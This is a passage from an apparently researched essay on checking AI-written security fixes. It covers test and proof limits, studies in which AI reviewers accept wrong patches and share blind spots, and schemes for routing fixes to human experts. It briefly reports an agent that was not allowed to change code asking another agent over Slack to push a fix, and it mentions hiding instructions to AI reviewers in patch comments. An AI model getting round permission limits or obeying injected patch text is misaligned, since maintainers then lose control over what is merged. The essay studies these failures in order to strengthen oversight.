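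Projects can't get all of this saving yet, because PatchBench's comparison needs a correct fix, and a maintainer with a new patch has only the old program to compare it with. That comparison can reveal accidental changes, but it can't show whether the intended changes are right. For example, the old version of `store_field` overflows on a 300-byte header, so the maintainer can't use it to tell how a correct version should handle that header. Comparing two candidate fixes may be more useful. If one enlarges the buffer and the other refuses the header, the maintainer can see that she has to decide whether the program should accept headers that long.

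The errors that survive are also likely to be harder to spot than the average error, and they are rare enough for reviewers to stop expecting them. A required rate of 38% may therefore be harder to meet than it looks.

### Proving that a fix holds for every input

A formal proof covers all inputs at once. Someone writes an exact statement of what must hold, and software checks that it follows from the code. For the C example, the statement could be:

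for every field, whatever its length, `store_field` writes at most 256 bytes into the buffer

The proof for Fix B needs only the earlier argument that its check comes directly before the copy. No proof exists for Fix A, because `read_comment` can still pass on a 257-byte field.

The reviewer can then read one line instead of the code, so an error in that line becomes the main risk. If someone writes "every header" instead of "every field", Fix A has a valid proof. The statement may also be true but too narrow. The faulty repair that copies only 256 bytes and then passes the original length to `process` satisfies it, although the program then reads neighbouring memory. A function that rejects every field satisfies it too. A better statement would also limit what the program reads and list the fields it must accept, which brings back the question of 300-byte headers. The proof also depends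 on assumptions about things outside the statement, such as the compiler and any library code taken on trust.

Rules about memory are easier to state than rules about permissions because they are much the same for every program. A program must stay inside its buffers, must not use memory after releasing it, and must not let a number exceed the range of its type. Permission rules depend on the project, so somebody has to write down who may do what, along with every exception.

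Repair tools already use proof in a limited way. *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ExtractFix, which checks candidate patches with a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions. Here, the solver looks for values that would still violate a security constraint after the patch. If it proves that none exist, the constraint holds for every input the analysis covers. The ExtractFix benchmark contains only 30 tasks from three projects, according to Shen and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about larger software.

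How much work a proof takes depends mainly on how much code the statement involves. For `store_field`, a tool has to consider one function and one condition. The mruby flaw would take much more work, because the rule there connects how the compiler packs arguments with what another part of the program expects. Someone who knows both parts would have to write that rule, describe the functions in between, and update all of it when the code changes, and the experts who could do this are already short of time. For now, proof therefore makes most sense for small pieces of critical code that rarely change, and for memory rules that a tool can supply itself.

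Shen and colleagues suggest a use of similar methods that takes less work. A tool can treat the input as an unknown and solve for values that would make the program run the lines a patch changed. This could find test inputs that fuzzing misses, though it wouldn't prove the patch correct.

### The AI Cyber Challenge and CodeMender

The largest trial of automatic checking so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The systems searched real C and Java projects containing 63 vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had planted. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credits.

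All seven systems rebuilt the program and reran the attack before submitting a patch, and six also ran the project's tests. Three asked a language model to judge the patch, and two fuzzed the patched program. The organisers then tested each patch against the attacks that all the teams had found, so a patch that blocked only the attack its own team had found could still fail. Five teams had more than 75% of their patches accepted. The other two had 31.7% and 23.3% accepted, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few projects.

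The winner, Team Atlanta, earned 171 points for patches. Each accepted fix was worth three to six points, so the team had between 29 and 57 accepted. But nobody had to maintain the software afterwards, and a team lost only 6% of its points on a project if half of its submissions there were wrong. A maintainer who received patches of that quality would probably stop reading them.

People examined the patches after the competition. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which 16% to 38% of the patches from Team Atlanta's system and from Claude Code were still wrong after passing every automatic check. Team Atlanta's system has since solved 48.4% of the PatchBench tasks, while Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.2% on a smaller budget. Two other finalists' systems did worse than Codex with the same model. An elaborate sequence of checks evidently doesn't make up for weaker patches or an older design.

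Google DeepMind designed CodeMender to show reviewers only patches that pass its automatic checks that they fix the root cause, work correctly, break nothing and follow the project's style. SecurityBrief UK reports that CodeMender's tools analyse the code before a change and test it afterwards. Google's researchers and then the project's maintainers still review each patch. According to TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*, 72 fixes had gone into open-source projects by October 2025, after six months of work, or about 12 a month. Some were in projects of up to 4.5 million lines. The total doesn't show how many patches the checks or the researchers rejected, so we can't judge from it how much reading the checks saved.

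### Running the code and reading it

1Password reports that Anthropic, in its feedback on the FLAWED study, recommended making verification "execution-grounded rather than inspection-based", with experts as final reviewers at current model capabilities. This is good advice for rejecting patches. A test takes little effort to run, and a failure is hard to dispute and doesn't depend on the reviewer's mood or how persuasive the agent's explanation is. Maintainers shouldn't have to spend an hour reading a patch that a 20-minute fuzzing run would have ruled out.

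However, "rather than" is too strong. The researchers know what their tests missed mainly because people read the patches afterwards. That is how Shen and colleagues found the last 7%, and how Yu and colleagues found the 172 patches that bypassed a check. Inspection is also better for spotting a fragile design. In the Spring AI case, a reviewer who sees that a patch leaves the unsafe evaluator in place can object without finding an input that gets past the new barrier.

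*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides another estimate of what tests miss. The researchers used AI agents to build 353 artificial programs with planted flaws, then asked other agents to find and fix the flaws without seeing the security tests. GPT-5.6 Luna then gave one patch per program two separate ratings from 0 to 100, based on the patch, the test results and a correct fix. If the ratings differed by more than 20 points, a security expert decided.

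The two ratings disagreed on 41 of the 353 patches, and experts judged 29 of those incomplete. Of the 100 patches that passed all the tests, experts judged 8 incomplete. If the experts saw only the 41 disputed patches, as the procedure suggests, 8% is a minimum, because nobody checked the passing patches on which the ratings agreed. Both ratings came from the same model, so they could easily agree on a mistake. The programs were also small, with a median of about 1,000 lines, and tests may miss more in large ones.

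After the automated checks finish, an expert still has to decide what the program should do, which in the C example means deciding whether 300-byte headers are valid. She also has to decide which attackers matter. If only the program writes comments, a 300-byte comment may be harmless, but if anyone can send the user a file, it is an attack. To judge whether the tests were the right ones, she has to check whether the harness called `read_comment`, whether anyone tried lengths of 256 and 257, and whether the agent had seen the tests beforehand.

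Tools can make that last judgment easier. *EviRepair* lists the claims it could not confirm as unverified cases alongside its test results, so a reviewer knows where to start. The list can't include a caller that the tool and everyone else have missed, so the project still needs somebody who knows the code to look for such callers.

Anthropic's qualifier "at current model capabilities" is reasonable for choosing tests, since a more capable model might well do that better than most maintainers. It applies less well to the other two decisions. A model could learn a project's habits and predict that its maintainers would accept 300-byte headers, but whether the format should allow them is up to the people responsible for the project.

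## When AI reviews AI fixes and people check only some

Patches that pass every automatic check still need review. A second model can review one for 12 cents or less, while half an hour of an engineer's time cost $36 in the earlier triage example. But the saving only matters if the model can spot errors that the checks missed.

### How often Claude accepts a wrong patch

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this in November 2026 on 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, the website framework. The patches were meant to fix ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but stricter tests based on the developers' own fixes, followed by a recheck of every label, showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct.

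Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed every patch once at low, medium and high effort. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers. Opus is the most capable of the three models and Haiku the smallest. The reviewers could read the whole codebase and run their own tests, but they had no internet access and could not see the stricter tests.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
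|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

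More effort helped every model, although Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium effort. Even at the best setting, the AI reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, about 9% of the patches that Opus accepts at high effort are wrong. If half of incoming patches are wrong, which is closer to the results for hard security flaws, nearly a third of the accepted patches are wrong.

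The AI reviewers often identified the error in their feedback but accepted the patch anyway. Haiku at high effort accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews its feedback named the defect that made the patch wrong. Across all nine settings, this happened in 111 of 290 mistaken acceptances. A project that looks only at the verdict misses these warnings. If it sent a human reviewer the patches Haiku accepted despite naming the defect, as well as those it rejected, the reviewer would see 43 of the 55 wrong patches instead of 27. Nobody counted how often the feedback on correct patches raised similar concerns, so the reviewer might also see many correct patches.

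Some of these acceptances may have been right. An AI coder judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test checked behaviour that the bug report didn't require. It found only six where the report clearly required it, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted just one of those. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate, but the error rate on clear mistakes could be well below 45%.

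The results may overstate or understate how well AI reviewers judge security fixes. The instructions told reviewers to treat security remarks as feedback, not grounds for rejection, so a model told to look for vulnerabilities might do better. Opus also remembered many of the official fixes. Given only the bug reports for 67 issues, it reproduced 38 of the fixes in full, not counting lines it could have copied from the reports. It accepted more wrong patches on the issues it remembered fully (57% against 31% at high effort), perhaps because it compared each patch with the remembered fix and checked the code less carefully. It could not do this for a newly found vulnerability, which has no official fix. Zax Shen also develops a tool that uses AI reviewers to approve code, although the results do not make such a tool look good.

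Models do far worse when no test could settle the question. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied changes to agent instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project, rather than security fixes. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 valid concerns about 446 proposed changes, most often that something was missing. Three AI reviewers with access to the full project each raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns, and together they raised 6.9%. When one file referred to a directory that did not exist, a human reviewer objected, but one of the AI reviewers praised the folder structure.

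The scoring gave an AI reviewer no credit for valid concerns that the people had missed, so the low percentages don't mean its reviews were worthless. Similar tools do much better on ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which single tools find 20% to 32% of the issues. Fix review falls somewhere between the two cases because it involves questions about both code and what people want.

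### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

A project could add a second AI reviewer and reject any patch that either one rejects. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of wrong fixes. If their errors are independent, both miss a given wrong fix 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they make identical errors, both miss it 20% of the time, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, with a miss rate *m* for each reviewer and a correlation ρ between their misses:

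share that both miss = *m*² + ρ · *m*(1 − *m*)

At a correlation of 0.5, the two reviewers together miss 12%. The second reviewer still helps, but far less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

The Claude study has enough detail to calculate the correlation between two reviewers' errors. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort both rejected 22, only Opus rejected another 7, and only Haiku rejected another 5. Both accepted the remaining 21, compared with about 13 if their errors had been independent. The correlation is about 0.57. Together they let through 38% of the wrong patches, compared with 47% when Opus was the only reviewer.

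These two models come from the same company, and a reviewer from another developer might miss different things. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some or all of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. The experiment has a single author, and the records for some of the reviews are incomplete.

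Having a different model review code can also make the code worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming puzzles and then correct each other's solutions without running them. Claude's corrections raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that worked from 71.6% to 89.7%, but GPT-5.5's corrections lowered the share for Claude's programs from 91.4% to 82.8%. A project is therefore safer if the second model can object to a patch but not rewrite it.

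It may also become harder to find models that err differently. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are after allowing for chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A basic measure therefore counts only the agreement beyond that:

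similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for whether models pick the same wrong answer and how confident they are. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

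These were multiple-choice tests on models that are now old, and nobody has repeated the analysis on security patches. The direction of the results is still worrying for fix review, because a project will rely most on AI reviewers when their errors are hardest for people to see.

Shared errors also weaken voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but was often outvoted. A project that consults several AI reviewers should therefore send a patch to a person if even one reviewer raises a well-supported objection. This will cause more false alarms, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that elaborate instructions can make a model criticise correct code more often.

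People may be useful as second reviewers because their errors differ from those of models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, the errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. If a person and a model each miss 20% of wrong fixes, and their misses have a correlation of 0.2, about 7% of wrong fixes get past both. With two models whose misses are as correlated as the Claude pair's, 13% would. Nobody has measured the correlation between people and models on patches, so this example only shows how much it could matter.

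### The argument for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace people as the default reviewers of code. He says agents can already find defects, enforce a project's style and explain changes to the team more cheaply than people can. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and he thinks the errors they catch no longer justify that time.

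He is most persuasive about the usual compromise, in which AI writes the code and a person must approve it. As agents write more, the queue grows and the person starts approving whatever looks right and passes the tests. Human review then delays the project without protecting it. The Braz experiments support part of this, since many developers missed vulnerabilities even in short programs.

His evidence that agents are ready is weaker. The paper reports no new experiment and relies heavily on agents' success on SWE-bench, which tests whether they can *write* a fix that passes a project's tests. The stricter tests in the Claude study reject 18.6% of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified. Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person must be legally accountable, but he would let agents approve ordinary bug fixes alone. A browser's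 security fix could count as either a high-risk change or an ordinary bug fix.

The evidence on correlated errors is the most serious objection to Monperrus's proposal. He accepts that a model may overlook the same flaws it tends to write, and suggests requiring several agents to agree and using specialised models for security. But Opus and Haiku often accepted the same wrong patches. An attacker can also exploit weaknesses the AI reviewers share by hiding instructions to them in a comment or other text in the patch. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this, which matters a great deal for open-source projects because they accept patches from strangers.

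On accountability, he notes that laws and organisations assume a named person made the decision. When a fix fails, somebody has to warn users, explain what happened and ship another one, and an agent can't take responsibility for that. But a maintainer who signs off 200 patches without reading them is accountable only in a formal sense. Accountability is a good reason for a person to decide which changes agents may approve and to answer for the results, but that doesn't mean she must read every change.

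A reviewer also needs to know what the project is meant to do. Monperrus would keep human review for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. This exception is larger than it sounds because projects leave many requirements unwritten. The instruction-file study suggests that access to the whole project doesn't give AI reviewers this knowledge, since the ones it tested had that access and still missed most of what people objected to.

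### Choosing which fixes people read

These objections support keeping people involved, but they don't create more hours. A project can use the hours it has on the fixes where a person is most likely to prevent harm. *Selective review* of this kind could work as follows:

1. The project discards every patch that fails its automatic checks.
2. It scores the harm that a mistake in each remaining fix would do. The score depends on what an attacker could gain, how many people run the code, and how quickly the project could ship a correction.
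3. It estimates the chance that each fix is wrong, mainly from disagreement among the checks. Two models may reach different verdicts, a model may approve a patch but describe a defect in it, or a debate between models may end unresolved. SecProbe used a simple version of this when it sent experts the patches on which two AI ratings differed widely.
4. It multiplies the harm by the chance of error, ranks the fixes and sends the highest to experts.
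5. Experts also review a random sample of the rest, just as carefully and without seeing the AI's verdicts.
6. The project uses the errors in that sample to estimate how many wrong fixes it has accepted. If they share a pattern, it changes the ranking.

Multiplying the chance of error by the harm matters because harm varies much more than the chance of error. A fix with a 2% chance of being wrong in a program with a million users puts an expected 20,000 users at risk, while one with a 20% chance in a program with 1,000 users puts an expected 200 at risk.

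Ranking by disagreement can't find errors that every check misses. Opus and Haiku disagreed about only 12 of the 55 wrong patches, and the 21 that both accepted would have looked safe. An expert would review those 21 only if they were selected by harm score or in the random sample.

### 1,000 fixes and 200 expert hours

Suppose 1,000 fixes have passed the automatic checks and 50 of them are wrong. For simplicity, every wrong fix does the same harm. The project has 200 expert hours, a review takes one hour, and experts catch 80% of the wrong fixes they read. The project sends experts the 150 fixes ranked most likely to be wrong and keeps 50 hours for a random audit of the other 850. The ranking is good but imperfect, so the top 150 contain 30 of the 50 wrong fixes.

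| | Fixes | Wrong | Read by experts | Wrong fixes caught | Wrong fixes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 150 | 30 | 150 | 24 | 6 |
| The rest | 850 | 20 | 50 | about 1 | about 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | about 25 | about 25 |

If the experts had instead spent all 200 hours on randomly chosen fixes, they would have caught about 8 errors and the project would have accepted 42 wrong fixes. A ranking no better than chance would give the same result, so the improvement depends on how well the ranking works. It also depends on the time per review, since at three hours each the experts could read only 66 fixes.

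The audit is mainly meant to show how many errors slipped through, but a sample of 50 fixes is too small to do this well. The 850 remaining fixes include 20 wrong ones, yet there is a 38% chance that the experts find none in their sample. If they find none, the project still can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that about 60 of the 850 are wrong. If they find exactly one, the best estimate is 21 wrong fixes, but the result is compatible with anything from one to more than 100.

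Rarer errors need much larger samples. The table assumes that experts never miss an error, so real audits would do worse.

| Fixes audited | Chance of finding an error if 5% are wrong | If 1% are wrong | If 0.1% are wrong | Highest error rate still plausible after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% | 5.8% |
| 200 | over 99% | 87% | 18% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 63% | 0.3% |

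The last column uses 95% confidence. A project can combine several months of audits to get a larger sample, but the total is misleading if a new model started writing or reviewing the patches partway through. Better models make auditing harder because errors become rarer and each release makes earlier audits less relevant.

Auditing the riskier fixes more often will find more errors, but the project then has to correct for the oversampling when it estimates the overall error rate. If risky fixes are four times as likely to be sampled, each error found among them should count a quarter as much as an error found among the others. Every fix also needs some chance of selection, or the estimate won't cover those left out.

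### Whether the routing works

Anthropic already lets its own model, Claude, determine which launches need the security team's approval, though Claude reviews project designs rather than fixes. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, describes the arrangement in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Claude reads the design for a new project and assesses its security risk. Once the security team trusted these assessments, it let other teams approve their own launches when Claude rated the risk low enough.

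Anthropic reviews code in a similar way. Claude writes about 80% of the code that the company merges, and several AI reviewers, each with a narrow task, examine every proposed change. The company sorts its codebase by risk and requires human approval for changes to the most sensitive parts. New AI reviewers start in "shadow mode", where people must approve their comments. The security team tests these reviewers by inserting malicious changes. People later check a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones.

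Clinton reports that AI reviewers now leave substantive comments on 54% of changes, up from 16%, and that the current checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Neither figure measures how many launches that Claude rated low risk turned out to be dangerous, or how many errors people found in the sampled approvals. Anthropic, which sells the models it is describing, must have some of this information, and publishing it would be more useful than another description of the process.

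Clinton says that narrowly focused reviewers "do not share biases and blindspots", but gives no measurements. Separate tasks probably help, since each reviewer looks for something different. But if the reviewers all run on Claude, the results for Opus and Haiku are a reason to doubt that their errors are independent. In his one example of a human check working, an agent that was not allowed to change code asked another Claude agent over Slack to push a fix, and a human review stopped it.

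Clinton cites Intercom, a customer-service software company that automatically approves 19% of its code changes. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. This is the closest thing to evidence from actual results, and it suggests that automatic approval needn't make software less reliable. But other improvements could explain the drop in downtime, and an unfixed vulnerability usually causes no downtime until someone attacks it.

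Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes fixed rules for how much human approval a change needs at banks and other regulated businesses. The level depends on whether the change affects a function that regulators want people to oversee, how close it is to customers, whether the business can reverse it, and how sensitive the data are. A person must approve both the plan and the release of a change to loan approvals, but only the release of a change to a banking app. Agents can release changes to internal tools by themselves. When the right level is uncertain, the system is supposed to apply the strictest one.

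The published rules don't always do this. They send customer-facing changes to the middle level before checking whether the system is confident in its classification, so an uncertain change to a banking app never reaches the strictest level. The rules also address regulators' concerns better than attackers' methods. Kang's example of a change that agents can release on their own is adding a field to an internal log. That field could expose a password, as the log did in the 2022 Braz experiment.

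Kang estimates that the scheme would keep 84% to 97% of the speed of unsupervised agents. He calculated this from assumed shares of work and assumed speeds at each level, and the paper has no data from real use. It lists the accuracy of the classification as a question for future research.

A direct test would have experts review every fix in a large batch, including those the ranking called safe, and then count how many of the wrong fixes the ranking had flagged for review. In the worked example, this means reading all 1,000 fixes, which takes five times the hours the project has. Even then, with 50 wrong fixes, the project could estimate the share the ranking caught only to within about 14 percentage points. A test that needs less expert time could use old vulnerabilities whose first patch later proved incomplete, and check whether the ranking would have sent that patch to an expert. However,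 the models' training data may have included reports that those patches were incomplete.
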